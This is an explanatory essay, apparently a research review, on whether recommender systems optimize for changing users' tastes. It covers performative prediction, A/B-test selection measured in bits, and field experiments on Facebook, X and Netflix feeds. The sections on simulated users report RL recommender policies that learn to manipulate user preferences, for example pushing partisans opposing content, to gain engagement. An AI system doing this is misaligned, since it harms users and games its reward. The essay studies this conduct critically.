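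An A/B test can find what retraining misses because it tries each model on a separate group of users and compares the results. (If both models retrain on pooled logs, the other model gets some of the benefit of steering, so the test underestimates that benefit.) A test of 0.65 against 0.625 would favor 0.65, but the next retraining would start to undo the gain. Version B of the video recommender would also lose its advantage. Once the logs included enough data on first episodes, which people click on only 20% of the time, retraining would correct the flaw and the cooking video would return to the top slot. The advantage would last only if it came from something that retraining doesn't change, such as a bonus for first episodes in the value formula.

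The result from population-based training carries over to companies only to a limited extent. That method copied whole networks every few steps, which left ordinary training little time to correct them, and the effect weakened when the copying was less frequent. A large platform's model trains on an enormous number of examples between launch decisions. The things that survive this training are mostly settings that staff choose, such as weights, reward definitions and architectures.

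Retraining doesn't always converge. If people always did the opposite of what the model predicted, retraining could make its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data change little enough when the model changes. A ranking network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by treating the data as a response to the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

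Under similar conditions, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most proportional to how strongly the data respond to changes in the model. If recommendations barely affect people, a system can gain little by steering them.

### Simulated users whose tastes can change

Simulations show what a learner might do if the effect on people were large. In the one by Carroll and colleagues, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users drift towards preferences that they expect future recommendations to satisfy. Around 80 and 270 degrees they also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from people who have moved there. The researchers trained some policies to maximize immediate engagement and others to maximize it over a longer horizon:

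| Policy | Engagement | Value of the same choices under initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from items that users would have considered worthless at the start. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalized policy was also rewarded for choices that users would have valued under their initial preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which few companies would accept.

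Another long-horizon policy learned this from logged data, without live users. The researchers fitted a model of users to 7,500 logged sequences of ten interactions each and trained the policy entirely inside that model. When tested on the original simulated users, the policy scored 6.40 on engagement and −1.24 under their initial preferences.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a policy as exploiting user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected users' later preferences. This definition is close to the question that the commenter reallyeli asked on the Effective Altruism Forum.

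Their simulated recommender recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five users. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.40 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.10 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side raise partisan users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 0.75.

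With left-wing users, the policy found by Q-learning spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences didn't respond to recommendations, and the policy showed that user centrist articles.

Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article lowers the expected clicks from that recommendation by 0.30. If 15 left-wing articles follow, total expected clicks still rise as long as the right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 0.02.

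However, a much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It made its first ten recommendations at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful policy when a safer one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also suggest that tampering gained little, even in an environment built to reward it. The comparison isn't clean, since a random start also shows partisan users some opposing articles. But if the gain was that small in a simulation with three possible actions and unlimited training, it would be easy to miss in the logs of a real platform.

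All these results hold only if recommendations change preferences in a consistent way, some preferences produce more engagement than others, and the extra engagement arrives while training or selection still counts it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that real settings may differ.

The simulations use opposite rules for how people change. In the news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, seeing a subject makes people like it more, whereas in the tampering study, seeing opposing political content strengthens people's existing political tastes. A policy that worked on one kind of user could backfire on the other, and only experiments on real people can show whether either rule is roughly right.

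### How much A/B tests can select

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts. These include tests of prices and notifications as well as ranking.

Choosing the best of n variants in an A/B test provides at most log₂ n bits of information, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 variants and 17 for 100,000. Picking one video from 1,000 candidates also takes about 10 bits, so a test of 1,000 variants provides roughly enough information to specify one recommendation for one user. That is too little to specify a plan for leading each of a billion people through a different series of videos, but it is enough to select a general setting, such as a bonus for first episodes, which the ranking model then applies to everyone.

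Selection accumulates over successive rounds of testing. Choosing one of 1,000 variants in each of ten rounds could supply about 100 bits of selection, although a decision to launch or drop a single change supplies at most one bit.

Measurement noise reduces these figures. If the true effects of 1,000 variants on retention follow a bell curve, as the post values did in the earlier example, a perfect test would pick a winner that is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations better than the typical variant. If the random error in each measurement is as large as the real spread between variants, the winner's average lead falls to 2.3 standard deviations. About one variant in 90 is that good, so the test supplies only about 6.5 bits. If the error is three times the spread, the apparent winner is only about one standard deviation better than the typical variant, and about one variant in six would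 match it.

Retention is one of the harder things to measure. In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, Jeunen and Pokharna (2024) describe how the Indian company ShareChat relies on supporting metrics when its main long-term metric doesn't change significantly. These supporting metrics can be hard to interpret. If a new version leads to fewer but longer sessions, with more views and less engagement, someone has to decide whether that is an improvement.

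Most tests are also short. Sigerson and colleagues give a typical range of three days to three months, and companies usually extrapolate from the results. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test will capture less than 30% of it. A change that worked by slowly altering people's tastes could take even longer to show its effect.

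Short A/B tests seem to predict longer-term results fairly well. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks agreed with the decision after two months 95% of the time. A/B tests can therefore select for results two months away after only two weeks. But the high agreement also suggests that few of the variants people test trade a large short-term loss for a later gain, as a strategy of changing users often should.

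The best-known exceptions concern quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of trashy or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In these cases a longer horizon favored better content, at least by the companies' own standards. Other changes could still keep people coming back by making their tastes narrower or more extreme, and people might not recognize such a change from its effect on retention.

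Staff judgment also limits the search, because launch decisions depend partly on costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. Sigerson and colleagues found that people distrust elaborate predictions of long-term effects when nobody can explain why the predictions changed. This makes it harder to launch an effective strategy that looks strange, but a version that polarized its users might look like an ordinary improvement in relevance.

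Guardrail metrics, which a new version must not worsen beyond a set limit, have a similar weakness. They can catch a rise in user reports or a fall in revenue. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) says that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. A small harmful effect could therefore pass many tests in a row. For the same reason, a company that wanted to select for polarization directly would find it hard to do so.

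### The model or the company

Whether a recommender counts as myopic depends on how much of the process around it is treated as part of the optimizer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several things people might mean by saying that a platform maximizes something. The value formula uses predicted actions on a single item. Launch decisions use results from tests that last one or two weeks. Teams often have goals for 6 to 12 months and measure progress against a group of users who didn't receive the new features. The company as a whole pursues daily users, revenue and measures of quality.

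If the model is the optimizer, it searches thoroughly for items that will produce an immediate response and can compare thousands of candidates for every user, but it cannot choose its own objective. If the company is the optimizer, the horizon is longer and many more actions are available, since staff can rewrite the objective or redesign the app. But the company's search is slow and coarse, because estimating which weights would maximize retention takes so many large, long experiments that companies can explore only a small part of the possibilities. Companies also want things besides retention, including good relations with advertisers and regulators.

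The two views imply different behavior. A myopic model on its own would keep showing clickbait for as long as people clicked on it, but a company that cares about retention might give up those clicks, as YouTube did with tabloid-style videos. So evidence that a platform accepts a short-term loss for a long-term gain may not show how far ahead its model looks. Stuart Russell describes an algorithm that learns to manipulate individuals, which would combine the company's long horizon with the model's detailed knowledge of each user. The outer loop can't produce that combination by picking among short-sighted models, because its choices carry too little information, but it could do so by choosing a long-term reward for a reinforcement learner to pursue.

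YouTube has automated part of the work of choosing changes to its recommender. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini models that propose changes to a ranking model, write the code and run live tests. The ranking model already uses reinforcement learning to estimate long-term value from what happens within a session. One agent searches for changes that do well on past data. Another uses YouTube's main business metrics, subject to guardrails, to decide each day which candidates to test on users. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers working by hand. Having ten times as many variants to choose from adds only 3.3 bits to a single choice, but faster experiments also let the agents build on earlier results.

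Seven changes on one part of YouTube had small effects on the main site-wide metric, ranging from −0.02% to +0.06%, and three were indistinguishable from zero. All but one of the changes significantly improved the metric for that part of the site, so the search was partly optimizing for a local metric. *EvoRec* (2026), which describes a similar system designed to run without human intervention, reports larger gains of 1.85% in revenue and 1.02% in click-through from a live test.

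The most important change at YouTube was to the objective. An agent analyzed user logs and added a factor to the reward based on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It also adjusted four settings of the existing reward in two weeks. Engineers had tried for months without finding values that improved both the local and the site-wide metrics. Wang and colleagues at YouTube write that people now only need to supply the initial research idea and review the final results. Those results are the same business metrics that the agents are trying to raise.

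## How to measure a recommender's optimization power

The bits used above to compare A/B tests come from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs two ingredients. A preference ordering ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline gives the probability of each outcome if no optimizer is at work. The optimization power of reaching an outcome x is then

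−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline. If eight outcomes are equally likely, reaching the second best is worth −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and reaching the best is worth 3. Every extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck.

The result can change greatly with the preference ordering. A feed that shows the newest of 500 million posts gets 29 bits if newer posts rank higher, but it may do no better than picking at random if posts are ranked by engagement. Sorting by time also takes very little computation. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores how many options an optimizer has to try. He replied that judging how impressive a solution is requires a more complicated measure, and he reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many domains.

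### From a chosen post to a user's response

In 2023, Twitter said its feed drew about 1,500 candidates per request from hundreds of millions of posts, with roughly 500 million new posts each day. When posts are ranked by predicted score, picking the top one of 1,500 amounts to log₂ 1,500 ≈ 10.6 bits of optimization, while picking the top one of 500 million would amount to 28.9 bits.

The larger figure is an upper bound, because the ranking model scores only 1,500 of those posts, and the best one may not be among them. Some of those bits are also very easy to get. If one post in 500 is in Danish, a rule that shows a Danish reader only Danish posts supplies 9 bits without any model making a prediction.

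Both figures measure a post's place in the software's own ranking, not what the user does next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) offers a way to measure that too, by averaging the bits over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a random candidate has a 0.05 chance of a like and the top-ranked one has a 0.30 chance. A like counts as −log₂ 0.05 = 4.3 bits and no like counts as 0, so showing the top-ranked post averages 0.30 × 4.3 = 1.3 bits. Showing a random post would average 0.2. The choice that measured 10.6 bits as a selection therefore adds only about 1.1 bits when the outcome is whether the user likes the post.

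If the outcome is her political views next year, the same choice might add almost nothing. A recommender can therefore have a high bit count for selection but very little control over a person's life.

Another flaw is that an ordering doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a user would value three equally likely videos at 0, 9 and 10. A recommender that always shows the second scores 0.58 bits. One that flips a coin between the worst and the best averages 0.79 bits, although the user gets an average value of 5 instead of 9.

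*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two fixes that use these values, and neither works well. The first measures every outcome relative to the worst, so adding a disaster that never happens can push the measured power towards zero. The second converts values into probabilities, but doubling all the values doubles the number of bits, so the result depends on an arbitrary scale. The post leaves the problem open. For recommenders, this matters mainly when someone quotes a single figure, because that figure may depend more on the choice of worst outcome or scale than on the software.

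### Why a year of choices doesn't add up

Adding up the bits from every choice Twitter's feed software made would misleadingly suggest enormous optimization power, even if the figure for each choice is right. The software ran about 5 billion times a day, so at 10.6 bits each time, the total would be 53 billion bits a day.

Suppose the value of a random choice is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a recommender gets 0.6 every time. A random choice does at least that well 40% of the time, so each recommendation is worth 1.3 bits, and a hundred of them add up to 132 bits. But the total value of those hundred recommendations is 60, compared with an average of 50 for a hundred random choices. About one in 4,000 sets of a hundred random choices reaches 60, so the total is worth only 12 bits. The figure of 132 would be right if success meant getting at least 0.6 on every one of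 the hundred choices.

The number of bits also depends on whose view of the problem we take. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which to its programmers was a single piece of optimization they could reuse, while the program itself had to search for good moves in every game. Similarly, a trained ranking model makes billions of selections using the same parameters, and many of them repeat much the same discovery, for instance that someone who watches cooking videos will probably watch another.

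For claims about how feeds affect people, measuring the user's final state directly makes more sense. If one user in eight would have ended the year with views at least as extreme without the recommender, then reaching those views counts as 3 bits of optimization, regardless of how many posts the recommender chose. Those bits can be attributed to the recommender only to the extent that it made the outcome more likely, since some users would have reached those views anyway.

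### What prediction error leaves

In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, prediction errors cut the gain from picking the one with the highest score. The loss is easy to calculate if predictions and real values both follow bell curves and are jointly normal. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and call the correlation between them r. The real value v of a post with prediction p is then

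v = rp + √(1 − r²) e

where e is everything about the post that the prediction misses. Because e is independent of p, choosing a high prediction does nothing to raise it, and it averages out to zero. The expected real gain is therefore r times the expected value of the highest prediction.

For 1,500 candidates, the highest prediction averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.3, the post the software picks is in reality only about one standard deviation better than a typical candidate. Around one candidate in six is at least that good, so a selection of 10.6 bits on the predicted ordering amounts to about 2.7 bits on the real one.

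| Candidates | Bits of selection | Highest prediction | Real gain if r = 0.3 | Real gain if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 15,000 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 500 million | 28.9 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Doubling the correlation helps more than searching 333,000 times as many posts. This is a reason to be wary of arguments based on the size of a platform's catalog, and it supports the companies' decision to spend so much on better predictors.

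The correlation within a shortlist is usually lower than the correlation across all posts, because retrieval has already removed most of the obviously unsuitable ones. If the correlation is 0.6 across all posts and retrieval halves the spread of the predictions, the correlation within the shortlist is about 0.35. The ranking model then has to distinguish between fairly good posts, which is harder than separating good posts from bad ones.

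The value of r also depends on what "real value" means. A model's scores might have a correlation of 0.6 with whether the user clicks and 0.1 with whether she is glad afterwards. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,500 candidates would then raise clicks by 2.0 standard deviations and gladness by 0.3. If the second correlation were slightly negative, the same selection would leave her a little worse off than a random candidate would. Real values may also include more extreme cases than a bell curve allows, which would make the formula and the table unreliable for the very best posts.

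### Choosing items and composing them

Even a ranker that only chooses among existing posts has about 2³⁶⁹ ways to select and order 35 posts from 1,500. But software like X's scores each post separately, so it doesn't compare those arrangements.

A planner would compare whole sequences, so it would have more distinct actions to choose from than the ranker, even with the same items. For the earlier story told in two posts, it could predict 0.55 likes from showing them in order, while the ranker predicts 0.15.

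Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that one Netflix algorithm has traditionally selected and ordered the rows of the homepage, while separate rankers ordered the titles within each row. This gives the system more possible actions than ranking a single list would, but it can still only choose among titles that already exist.

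Generated content removes that limit in principle. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched its Sora app, both feeds of short AI-generated videos that people made by describing what they wanted. This use of generation mainly gives the ranker a larger pool. According to the table above, ten times as many candidates of the same general quality would add only about 0.2 standard deviations when r is 0.3.

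The effect could be much larger if the software generated videos for one viewer and kept revising them to raise their predicted scores, because it would no longer be sampling from the usual spread of quality. But the scores would also become less reliable, because the ranking model learned from videos that people had seen. JD.com had this problem on a small scale when its generator learned to produce suggestions that the ranker overrated. Some of the apparent gain would be prediction error, and a company would have to show the videos to users to find out how much.

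The change to sequences seems more important. A recommender without a generator can use only existing videos to lead the woman in the earlier example from cooking to the conspiracy series. A generator could make the missing videos, such as a cooking show whose host mentions the conspiracy in passing, and then another that dwells on it. This would give a system with a long horizon many more ways to change her tastes. A myopic system with the same generator would still make whatever she was most likely to click on next.

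### Better than what?

In an online discussion of whether recommender systems serve their users, someone who works on Netflix's recommender said that people would certainly prefer Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to a random selection. Another commenter was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to unwanted extra time on the site.

The remark is probably right about Netflix, but it shows how much the measurement depends on the baseline. Almost any sensible rule beats random selection, so a recommender can look powerful by that comparison while barely improving on a list of popular titles. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called working out the default distribution "the entire problem". Another objected that if you knew exactly how a system worked, nothing it did would surprise you, so it would no longer count as an optimizer.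 The reply was that the measure is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. Applying this to a feed requires deciding what people would have seen without the recommender.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much engagement Netflix would lose under three alternatives to its current recommender. The estimates come from a model fitted to the viewing of two million users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles available. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, recommending popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and returning to matrix factorization, the method Netflix used ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%.

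Picking the best of 7,000 titles counts as 12.8 bits of optimization, yet by these figures the recommender raises engagement only 19% above what random recommendations achieve. One reason is that subscribers can also find something to watch by searching or by using the row of titles they have already started, which stays the same in all three alternatives. Another is that even a random title comes from a catalog Netflix chose for its appeal.

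These are predictions from a model, since Netflix didn't give anyone a random homepage for the study. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomized experiment that showed people more or less of certain categories. That is good evidence that the model works for modest changes. A completely random homepage is a much larger change, and if it lasted for months it might also make people cancel, so 16% could easily be too low.

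Zielnicki and colleagues also divide up the gap between how often people watch a title recommended to them and how often an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap exists because the recommender picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 7% is the effect that showing the title would have on anyone, and 42% comes from showing it to people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. Crediting the recommender with the whole gap would therefore overstate its influence by about a factor of two.

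Aridor and colleagues report that recommendations drive approximately 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. The 80% figure calls for the same caution because it describes how people reach what they watch. Most of that viewing would apparently still happen with much worse recommendations.

Aridor and colleagues used a stricter baseline, Netflix's own recommender from a few weeks earlier. A 60-day experiment in early 2025 with about 8.6 million subscribers compared a frozen version with one that received every update. The updates increased total viewing and moved some of it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. The researchers think the shift occurred because a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data about other titles, and better models need less data to find a good match. This kind of test cleanly measures what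 two months of engineering added, but not what the whole system adds, because both groups had a mature recommender throughout.

### How far a platform can move its users

Another approach ignores the platform's goals and measures how much it can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

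Here z(u) is a recorded fact about a user under the current system, z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between them. Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a day. One alternative ranking would change their daily viewing by 5, 5 and 2 minutes, and another by 0, 1 and 2 minutes. The average changes are 4 minutes and 1 minute. Given those two options, the firm's performative power over political viewing is the larger average, 4 minutes a day.

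The definition works for creators as well as viewers. In the researchers' examples, z could be the time a viewer spends on radical content or the features of a creator's videos. The definition still depends on conventions for choosing the actions, people, outcomes and measure of distance, but it needs no preference ordering, and its baseline is the current system.

Performative power (P) also quantifies the earlier point that a company can gain little by steering people who barely respond to its recommendations. If L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, a model trained only on past data has an expected loss at most 4LP higher than that of the best model that accounts for its own effects. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, steering could lower the loss by no more than 0.04. A low P would therefore be evidence against Russell's mechanism.

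Power over users is different from success at an objective. A platform might be able to greatly change what people watch without knowing which change would make them stay longer. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm.

P is a maximum over the available actions, so the measured effect of any one of them is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues used earlier research on search advertising, which found that moving an ad from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression. That increase is small in absolute terms but is 21% of the click rate in the second position.

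In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave 85 people a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the page appeared. The rearranging took about 40 milliseconds. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. Swapping the first two results cut the original first result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points.

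The extension chose among its arrangements at random, with no model of the user and no objective. A choice between two orders is worth at most one bit, but the swap still reduced the top result's clicks by almost half. Much of a platform's power over what people click on therefore comes from controlling the page, and even a very weak optimizer would have that power.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to feeds. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, and someone using a search engine has usually asked for something specific. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what a person does on the next. That is reasonable for small swaps that people don't notice, but it means the experiment couldn't detect the lasting changes Russell describes.

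The method for turning such effects into a bound on performative power also assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect what another does, which is often false on a social network. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that influences collective behavior by choosing who observes whom, when users care about what others do and can't see how the platform makes that choice. Revealing more about one type of user raises collective action and revealing more about the opposite type lowers it, which sets upper and lower limits on what the platform can bring about. Within the model, total collective action depends on the mix of information in circulation but not on who receives it. If real networks work at all like this, a platform could influence a whole population's behavior without predicting any individual very well.

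## What field experiments show about effects on users

A change in ranking could affect how much people use a platform, what they see there, and what they believe or want afterwards. Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders learn to make people more predictable is about their beliefs and wants. Evidence about use or exposure alone can't settle the claim, because someone may spend hours on a feed and see quite different posts without changing her mind.

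Most of the experiments compare a platform's ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. That feed is a reasonable stand-in for what people would see without a recommender, though an imperfect one, because people often follow accounts that the ranking showed them.

### Time and engagement

During the 2020 U.S. election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) worked with Meta to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Over three months, those users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

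Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned them to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it. The average participant spent seven weeks in the study, and 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking off and of switching it on.

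Among people who started on X's chronological feed, 82% of those who moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

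Ranking seems to increase use, but it may not come close to producing the most engaging feed possible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. It assigned each person to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or credible news, and one also demoted toxic posts. Across the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

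The result for X is evidence against the view that its ranking was a strong optimizer of time spent. If the feed had been close to the maximum, reordering it by qualities such as compassion and curiosity should have reduced time spent. X may have been optimizing something else, since its value formula rewards replies and other actions as well as viewing. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people may have spent less time on their phones. Still, the reordering increased time spent on desktop, which X presumably cares about, even though the researchers weren't trying to increase it.

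### What people see

Effects on exposure are much larger. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed, then used a language model to classify them:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
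| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, which covers tweets from early 2023, found that the ranking heavily suppressed tweets with no likes. But when tweets were divided into twelve bands from the lowest like rate to the highest, the fifth band got the biggest boost, rather than the top one.

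Ranking also changed the tone of what people saw. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, and asked the user about all twenty, mixed together. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side than the newest tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

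The effect of Facebook's feed ranking on what users see is disputed. Guess and colleagues found that users of the chronological feed saw more political content and fewer uncivil posts than users of the ranked feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which made the ranking appear to protect users against misinformation.

But Meta had changed the ranking during the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March. Michael Wagner, the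 independent observer of the original research, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News.

If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share of content from untrustworthy sources by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would, by a rough calculation, have been about 22% below the chronological feed's without them, instead of 41%. The measures were in force for only part of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, so the true gap could be well above 22%. The ranked feed probably still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but the 41% figure comes from a feed that Facebook had altered for an emergency and later changed back.

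In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected real YouTube recommendations for videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. This fits poorly with the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" in which each video is more extreme than the one before. The finding describes YouTube after the company changed its recommendations in 2019, so it doesn't show what the earlier system did.

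### What people say they want to see

Ranking by engagement can give people what they want if they want what they engage with. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one in the study. Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those from a chronological feed, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones.

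The researchers then reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by these answers, which made the feed less angry and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a feed that gave people what they said they wanted might also be more one-sided.

Researchers can also ask what people want by surveying their general values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier. They measured 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security. They then used a language model to detect the same values in posts by accounts that each person followed, and examined which of those posts the ranking was more likely to put in the For You feed. Finally, they compared people's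 ranking of the values with the order in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 that they were exactly reversed.

Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified. The ranking thus tended mildly to favor posts at odds with what people say they value, more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was similar for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

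Overall, X's ranking amplified posts about conformity, security and tradition and held back posts about caring and dependability. People in most countries rate caring for others near the top of their values and tradition near the bottom. A feed with this bias would conflict with most people's values even if it were the same for everybody, so the conflict doesn't have to mean that X learned what each user dislikes.

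The researchers suggest that replies are responsible, but the evidence is thin. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures don't support that general claim. The correlation with people's values was between 0.22 and 0.41 for likes and reposts. For replies it was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. The analysis of individual engagement used 961 actions by 149 people, few of them replies, so the finding may depend on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

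In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set their own weights on the same kinds of values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. The gap between engagement and stated values therefore looks real, although its size depends on whether researchers ask about single posts or broad principles.

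### What people believe

The 2020 experiments found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that their findings "rule out even modest effects". That conclusion applies only to three months of one unusual autumn, and the emergency measures may have hidden some of the ranked feed's ordinary effect by making it milder than usual.

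On X, the effect depended on the direction of the switch. These are the estimates by Gauthier and colleagues, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions together | 0.12 | 0.02 |
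| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on, except the last, were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Among people who moved to the ranked feed, 41% had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The changes appeared mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

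Too little data alone doesn't explain the lack of a reversal. More than three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, and the combined estimate for switching the ranked feed off has a margin of error of only about 0.04, so the experiment could easily have detected a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Among users who started on the chronological feed, about 12% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who didn't move. By the end, the chronological feeds of those who moved would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who switch the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it, so much of its influence stays in their feeds. This could also explain why the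 Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect, since they switched the ranking off but never on.

This is a good explanation, but the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. Chronological-feed users were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference, but these users may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they read. A better test would switch the ranking on for chronological users and then off again, to see whether the same people kept their new opinions.

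### Short exposure and longer exposure

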